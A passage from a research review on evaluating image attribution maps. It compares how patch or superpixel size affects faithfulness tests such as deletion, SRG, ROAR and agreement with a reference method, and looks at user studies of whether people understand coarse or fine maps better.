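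| Method | How it scores superpixels | SRG |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, gaps filled from surroundings | Directly | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | Directly | 0.40 |
| LRP | Average of pixel scores | 0.35 |
| Occlusion | Directly | 0.33 |
| Adding one superpixel to an empty image | Directly | 0.25 |
| Saliency | Average of pixel scores | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | Average of pixel scores | 0.23 |

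Blücher and colleagues conclude that occlusion-based scores are more faithful than pixel scores. The table supports this for Shapley values, even when they use a different replacement from the test. But averaged LRP scores beat occlusion, so scoring superpixels directly is not enough. The comparison also changes both the attribution method and the unit, so it can't show whether directly scored patches are better than averages of the same method's pixel scores.

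### The test has a granularity of its own

When a map gives every pixel in a patch the same score, a test that removes single pixels has no basis for ordering them. Pihlgren and Främling removed tied pixels in an arbitrary fixed order. Each step removed a ninth of the photograph, or about 5.4 of the 49 grid squares, so most steps ended partway through a square. Smooth masks break these ties, which may explain part of the advantage that Pihlgren and Främling found for per-pixel scores.

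Other tests remove whole blocks. The size of the block can reverse the ranking of two maps, as an input with four pixels shows. Let the model be

$$f = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.55\,(x_3 \text{ or } x_4),$$

where every pixel is 1 and removal sets it to 0. The model ignores pixel 2, and pixels 3 and 4 are redundant.

Occluding one pixel at a time gives scores of 0.45, 0, 0 and 0. Pixels 3 and 4 each score 0 because either can replace the other. Occluding pairs gives 0.45 for pixels 1 and 2 together and 0.55 for pixels 3 and 4 together. Both maps are correct occlusion results for their patch sizes.

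The table shows results for the two maps with different removal blocks. The pixel test averages over all ways of breaking ties, and the pair test ranks each pair by its total score.

| Removal block | Pixel map, deletion | Pair map, deletion | Pixel map, SRG | Pair map, SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.493 | 0.535 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| One pair | 0.517 | 0.483 | −0.033 | 0.033 |

With single-pixel removal, the pixel map scores better because it ranks pixel 1 first, and removing pixel 1 lowers the output to 0.55. The pair map starts with pixel 3 or 4, and removing only one of them changes nothing. With pair removal, the pair map scores better because it starts with pixels 3 and 4, which together contribute 0.55, while the pixel map gives them a total of 0. The SRG ranking of the two maps reverses along with the deletion ranking, so SRG does not fix this problem.

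The result also depends on the order in which tied pixels are deleted. If the single-pixel test breaks ties from left to right, the deletion scores are 0.530 for the pixel map and 0.490 for the pair map, so the pair map does better. If it breaks them from right to left, the scores are 0.420 and 0.580, and the pixel map does better. A fair comparison of patch sizes should therefore average over tie orders and repeat the test with several block sizes.

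*Evaluate with the Inverse* shows how much block size can matter. It removes blocks of 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR, whose images are 32 pixels wide, and 32 by 32 on ImageNet. Much like SRG, the study compares each map's quality score with that of the reversed ranking. It then measures how much better this preserves the order of map quality than comparison with one random ranking. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the rank correlation improved by 0.150 with blocks but only 0.019 with single pixels. On CIFAR, it improved by 0.054 with either.

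The study attributes the larger ImageNet improvement to the higher quality of block-level explanations. Another possible reason is that its 10,000 trial maps were random. Random orders of 50,176 single pixels all remove pixels evenly across the photograph, so their deletion scores barely differ, but the scores for random orders of 49 blocks can differ a lot.

### Removing features and retraining

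Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2019 to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar images. The method scores the features of every image in a dataset, removes the highest-scored ones, retrains the network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Since the retrained network has learned from images with gaps, the gaps themselves should no longer reduce its accuracy. If accuracy still falls sharply, the removed features must have been useful. Surprisingly, many popular attribution methods did no better than random removal.

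*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) explains this largely by the sign of the scores. Fur may be evidence for "dog" but stronger evidence for "wolf", so it can receive a negative score when the model predicts "dog". ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first and leaves the fur in place. The retrained network can then learn to recognize dogs by their fur, and its high accuracy gives a correct map a poor rating.

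One remedy is to remove features by the absolute value of their scores. Another is to keep only the highest-scored features and measure how much accuracy remains. Cai and colleagues also replace full retraining with brief retraining of the network's final layer, which is about 100 times as fast when it uses a tenth of the images and a tenth of the training rounds.

In small-scale tests, all three gradient methods looked worse than random under ROAR when 90% of the features were removed. When the top 10% were kept instead, Integrated Gradients consistently ranked first. On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues measured the gap between the accuracy curves for keeping and removing the top features. Integrated Gradients had a gap of 21.5 on ResNet-50 but only 3.3 on a Swin transformer, where it was almost indistinguishable from random. A version that also averages over noisy copies of the input had a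 gap of about 30 on both models.

The sign problem is real, but part of the case for the new tests is circular. Cai and colleagues expected on theoretical grounds that Integrated Gradients would score best, and they treat that result as evidence that the tests work. The same result therefore cannot be independent evidence for Integrated Gradients.

They tested only gradient methods and did not vary patch size. In ROAR, larger patches could look better simply because removing a patch with a positive total also removes some negatively scored features. Retraining also requires explanations for the training images. For a million photographs, occlusion takes 197 million model runs with 16-pixel patches and 50 million with 32-pixel patches, before any retraining. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) warns that some evaluation strategies require a prohibitive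 amount of computation.

### Agreement with a reference method

A cheap method can also be compared with a more expensive one. Chen and colleagues compared SHEP with SHAP by cosine similarity, which for two lists of scores $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Most similarities for SHEP exceeded 0.8 on public recordings of bearings, even with the smallest patches, and on the researchers' own gearbox recordings. Masking or scaling each patch gave noticeably lower similarities, so high values are not guaranteed. Similarity was generally lower for two-dimensional representations of the signal, which have more patches.

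SHEP scores generally matched SHAP scores more closely with larger patches, but Chen and colleagues calculated both sets of scores at the same patch size each time. Their comparison therefore measures how well SHEP approximates SHAP, and doesn't test whether large patches preserve the explanation that small ones would have given.

Some of the rise in similarity may not reflect a better approximation. The cosine of two random lists with positive and negative entries typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ patches, which is 0.03 for 1,067 patches and 0.29 for 12. SHAP's sampling noise also lowers the similarity. If the noise has a quarter of the power of the true scores, even a perfect method reaches a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89. In the frequency domain, the timings suggest that SHAP made nearly ten times as many passes with the largest patches as with the smallest,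 which alone would raise a perfect method's similarity from 0.89 to 0.99.

Cosine similarity also ignores scale. In the earlier example of a classifier that needs any one of 100 sky pixels, each pixel has a Shapley value of 0.01. SHEP gives each pixel ½, the average of 0 for removing it from the full image and 1 for adding it to an empty one. The SHEP scores sum to 50 instead of 1, but their cosine similarity to the Shapley values is still exactly 1.

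### Comparing fine scores with coarse ones

Researchers could test whether coarse patches preserve a fine explanation by adding up the fine scores inside each coarse patch and comparing the total with that patch's own score. Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison. Their one-dimensional patches double in size at every level, so each coarse patch consists of whole finer ones, and they could make the comparison from their existing scores without running the model again.

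The sky example shows how different the answer could be. With the sky pixels split 99 to 1 between two patches, SHEP and SHAP agree on patch scores of ½ and ½, so their cosine is 1. But the cosine between these patch scores and the summed pixel scores of 0.99 and 0.01 is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{0.99^2 + 0.01^2}\,\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.71.$$

A low value could occur even if both sets of scores were correct. With exact scores, it would indicate interactions that cross patch borders. With sampled scores, some of the difference is noise, so researchers would need to repeat each calculation and see how closely two runs at the same patch size agree.

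A high value would not prove that the coarse map is adequate either. In the model $5x_1 - 5x_2$, the pixel scores add up to 0 and the patch score is also 0, so the totals agree even though the coarse map doesn't show the pixels' opposing effects. To detect this loss, researchers could divide each patch's score equally among its fine units and measure how far these values are from the original fine scores.

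### Equal numbers of model runs

Few studies give every patch size the same number of model runs. Pihlgren and Främling varied the number of runs from 50 to 8,000 but always used about 49 patches. Chen and colleagues used the same number of passes at every patch size, so larger patches should have needed fewer runs. Blücher and colleagues used only 25 superpixels in their final benchmark to ensure that the Shapley estimates converged. Comparisons of LIME with different numbers of superpixels come closer to equal runs, because the number of altered copies LIME runs through the model does not depend on the number of superpixels.

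The best patch size can depend on whether sizes are compared at equal numbers of passes or equal numbers of runs. On the 224-pixel photograph, 3,940 runs of permutation sampling are enough for ten passes with 16-pixel patches, about 39 with 32-pixel patches, and only two and a half with 8-pixel patches. A user limited to a fixed number of runs needs to know which size works best at that number. A researcher who wants to know how patch size affects faithfulness should increase the number of runs until the scores stop changing.

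Noise can easily dominate a comparison with too few runs. Pihlgren and Främling's version of LIME scored 6.8 points with 50 random copies, 24.1 with 400 and 25.8 with several thousand. At 50 copies, a coarser map could outperform a finer one simply because it has fewer scores to estimate.

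## Whether people read coarse or fine explanations better

Automatic tests can check whether a map is faithful, but not whether people can use it. Studies with people measure which map they prefer, how quickly they respond to it, and whether it helps them with a task, such as predicting the model's output or spotting its errors. These results can conflict, because people may like a map without learning anything about the model from it.

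### Naming the object from part of the photograph

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested MorphoSHAP, which scores nested shapes instead of square patches, with 43 participants and 150 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. Each participant saw 20 photographs with everything masked except the area that one of four methods scored highest. They picked the object's name from four options or answered "not sure". They then saw the whole photograph, its correct label and all four heatmaps, and chose the one or two heatmaps they found clearest and most accurate.

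One of the four methods was Grad-CAM, which weights a network's last internal feature maps by gradients, combines them into a coarse grid of scores, and enlarges the grid into a smooth heatmap.

| Method | What the map looks like | Object named correctly | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Smooth blobs | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | Shapes from the image | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | Regions that follow colour | 85.6% | 24.6% |
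| PartitionSHAP | Rectangles | 81.6% | – |

For each photograph, the researchers measured the area of MorphoSHAP's most important shape, then revealed each other method's highest-scored pixels up to the same area, so that no method had the advantage of showing more of the picture. The rule still favours MorphoSHAP, because it always shows a complete shape, while the cut-off can fall in the middle of another method's region.

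The study reports 976 trials, although 43 people with 20 photographs each would give only 860. With about 240 trials per method, the standard error of a difference between two methods is roughly 3 percentage points. MorphoSHAP's 2-point deficit against Grad-CAM and its 4-point lead over ShapBPT could both be due to chance, but its 8-point lead over PartitionSHAP probably isn't. MorphoSHAP also had the shortest median response time, 6.78 seconds, which Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret as low mental effort, but the differences in response time were not statistically significant.

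The preference shares add up to almost exactly 100% without PartitionSHAP, even though participants also saw its maps and could choose two. The figures are therefore probably shares of the votes for the other three methods, not of all trials. Even so, preference clearly didn't match task success. Grad-CAM had the highest naming accuracy but got far fewer votes than MorphoSHAP.

Naming the object does not test whether people understand the model. If a classifier recognizes wolves by the snow around them, a faithful map reveals only snow, and people cannot name the animal. A map that always revealed the main object would do well on this test whatever the model relied on. *ConEx* (2026) asks participants to match a highlighted part of an image to one of five candidate concepts. This also tests whether people can recognize what a map highlights, not whether the model uses it.

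### Which maps people prefer

The ShapBPT user study measured only preference. Rashid and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to rank four unlabelled maps for each of four photographs by how well the maps helped explain the prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the 80 rankings, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and rectangular splits in 6%. The comparison with rectangles is the most useful for patches because both methods had 1,000 model runs and differed only in their region borders. ShapBPT's lead over rectangles was highly significant, while its leads over Grad-CAM and LIME were only marginally so. The students said they liked ShapBPT's clear, crisp presentation.

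In another small study, six graduate students compared eight explanations of each of 200 photographs, with three students per photograph. Only one of the eight methods took its regions from Segment Anything, a general-purpose model for outlining objects. For 184 photographs, at least two of the three students agreed on the most understandable explanation, and they chose this method's for 137 of them. The methods also differed in how they calculated the scores, so the regions may not fully account for the preference.

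*Beyond Pixels* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of the regions. In it, 87 people recruited online rated LIME explanations of 20 photographs from 1 to 5. The explanations used five segmentation algorithms, adjusted to produce similar numbers of segments (about 21 per image on average) because a few large segments might give better explanations than many small ones. The study therefore tested only the effect of segment borders, not patch size.

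The last column of the table comes from a separate automatic test. It removes segments in order of importance until the predicted label changes, and measures the area under the model's confidence curve.

| Segmentation algorithm | Average rating | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 4.16 | 1.12 |
| Felzenszwalb | 3.25 | 1.49 |
| SLIC | 3.01 | 0.81 |
| Watershed | 2.59 | 0.79 |
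| Quickshift | 1.99 | 1.57 |

People strongly preferred regions that outline whole objects, but their ratings did not match the deletion scores. Watershed had the best deletion score and the second-lowest rating. Other automatic tests favoured Segment Anything. In one, removing the highlighted segments changed the label for 72 of 100 images with Segment Anything, compared with 33 to 44 with the other algorithms.

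Some users want to choose the regions themselves. In a survey of 20 people for *LIMEcraft* (2021), a version of LIME with adjustable superpixels, selecting one's own superpixels was among the most popular features. This can help users test a suspicion, but it also makes it easier to draw only the regions they already expect to matter.

### Why a tidy map convinces people

*AttributionLab* (2023) describes the basic problem as confirmation bias. When a map highlights the object, people tend to conclude, sometimes wrongly, that the network uses the object, because they would use it themselves.

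Large patches can cause the same mistake even when every score is right. Suppose a classifier recognizes horses by a watermark of 8 by 8 pixels, and in one photograph the watermark lies over the horse's leg. With patches of 56 by 56 pixels, the map highlights a square that shows mostly horse, with the watermark filling 2% of it. The high score is correct, but nearly everyone would read the map as evidence that the classifier has learned what a horse looks like.

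The crisp outlines in a superpixel map are also weak evidence of faithfulness, because they come from the colours in the photograph. Shuffling the scores among the superpixels would leave the outlines just as crisp, and the map might still highlight a recognizable part of the object. Smoothing a pixel map can mislead readers by removing isolated high scores that look like noise but may mark pixels the model is sensitive to.

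Changing the model can also make its maps more convincing. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combined adversarial training with a filter that blurs the network's internal features. The 65 participants in their study rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. But on ImageNette, a small set of photographs, the network with the most stable maps classified only 66.6% of images correctly, compared with 96.3% for an ordinarily trained network. The maps did about as well as before on a faithfulness test, so the ratings may have been justified, but they don't show how far to trust the model's predictions.

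### Judging whether the model is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured task success directly. They showed 320 people a photograph with the classifier's predicted label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap or three similar photographs from the training data. One heatmap method highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier. Another, Extremal Perturbation, looks for small regions with smooth edges that keep the class score high.

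The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, two-thirds of which the classifier had labelled wrongly.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

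Heatmaps made little difference on ImageNet, and Extremal Perturbation significantly reduced accuracy on dog breeds. The results were better on ordinary ImageNet photographs, weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur. Automatically accepting or rejecting those labels by their confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw a heatmap were right up to 88.8% of the time.

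The heatmap made without using the classifier did about as well as the real attribution maps. Heatmaps may therefore help people in this task by drawing attention to the object, without giving them any information about the model. For the same reason, the task would be a poor way to choose a patch size.

The study also does not compare coarse maps with fine ones. Nguyen and colleagues tried the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot but dropped them because the maps looked too noisy to be useful.

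Later research also found mixed results. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, found that heatmaps more often left people's performance unchanged than improved it, and sometimes reduced it. They also led people to assume that the model was right, even when its prediction was wrong or uncertain. A more convincing map could strengthen that assumption.

### Predicting what the model will do

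A stricter test is whether explanations help people predict a model's output on new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran this test with 1,150 participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation. They studied five images with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this twice with new examples. Hiding the heatmaps during the test prevented participants from reading the answer off them.

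In the first task, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a model separated two plant families by leaves that people could not tell apart by shape. The third used a pair of fox species that an ImageNet classifier often confused. The table shows participants' accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

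| Method | Unit of the map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Coarse grid | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | Patches | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | Pixels | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixels | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | Pixels | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | Pixels | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Coarse maps did best when people only had to notice that the model was using the background. The significant improvements on leaves all came from pixel maps, which can show details such as veins and edges. Nguyen and colleagues had dropped two of these three methods for looking too noisy, so a noisy look is a poor reason to exclude a fine map. The best granularity may depend on the size of the detail the user needs to find, but this evidence is only suggestive. The methods differ in much more than granularity,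 and the gap on leaves between 1.13 and 1.10 is too small to show that fine maps are better.

Colin and colleagues also gave one group heatmaps of areas that generally catch the eye, made without using the model. These slightly reduced accuracy on the husky task and hardly changed it on the leaves task. Their test therefore distinguished useful attribution maps from maps that contain no information about the model, which the test used by Nguyen and colleagues did not.

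No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps show which parts of an image the model uses, but not which properties of those parts. If both species have highlighted ears, a reader still doesn't know whether the model responds to their shape, colour or size. The maps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. Smaller patches could narrow the location from the head to the tip of an ear, but they wouldn't show which property of the ear matters.

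### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores poorly predicted how much a method helped people. Some of the least useful methods had among the best deletion scores. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) extends the analysis to insertion scores and to μFidelity, which checks whether the scores of randomly chosen groups of pixels match the change in output when those pixels are removed. Neither metric predicted usefulness any better than deletion scores did.

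In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, overlap with labelled objects also predicted people's accuracy poorly. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, three localization measures correlated with accuracy at only 0.15 to 0.22. In the other cases, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

Simplicity might be a better guide to a heatmap's usefulness on some tasks. Colin and colleagues estimated each heatmap's complexity from how well it compressed as a JPEG. Simpler maps were more useful on the husky task, but the results for leaves were inconclusive. Larger patches usually make a map simpler, so this fits the idea that coarse maps work well for coarse questions.

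These comparisons cover only a few attribution methods, and deletion scores might still help choose between patch sizes for a single method. But a better insertion or deletion score is not enough to conclude that people will understand the model better.

### Changing only the patch size

None of these studies varies the patch size while keeping the attribution method fixed. *Beyond Pixels* keeps the method and the approximate number of segments constant and changes the segment borders. The others change the method, the model or several things at once. Together, the studies provide good evidence that people like regions that match objects, but almost no evidence about whether 16-pixel or 32-pixel patches are easier to use.

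*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) shows how to test whether people read coarse or fine explanations better, although its explanations list human-readable attributes instead of scoring patches. Different groups of participants saw versions with 8, 16 or 32 attributes, so the amount of detail changed while the type of explanation stayed the same.

The same design would work with patches of 16, 32 and 56 pixels, provided the researchers first ran the attribution method until the scores stopped changing. A fourth group would see no explanation, and a fifth would see maps with the scores shuffled among the patches, to check that people were not just responding to a tidy picture. Colin and colleagues used about 30 participants per condition and spent about $50 to test one method on one task. At that rate, testing five groups on both the husky and leaf tasks would take about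 300 participants and cost about $500. If the best patch size depends on the question, the largest patches should reveal the snow behind the wolves but be too coarse to pick out the veins of a leaf.
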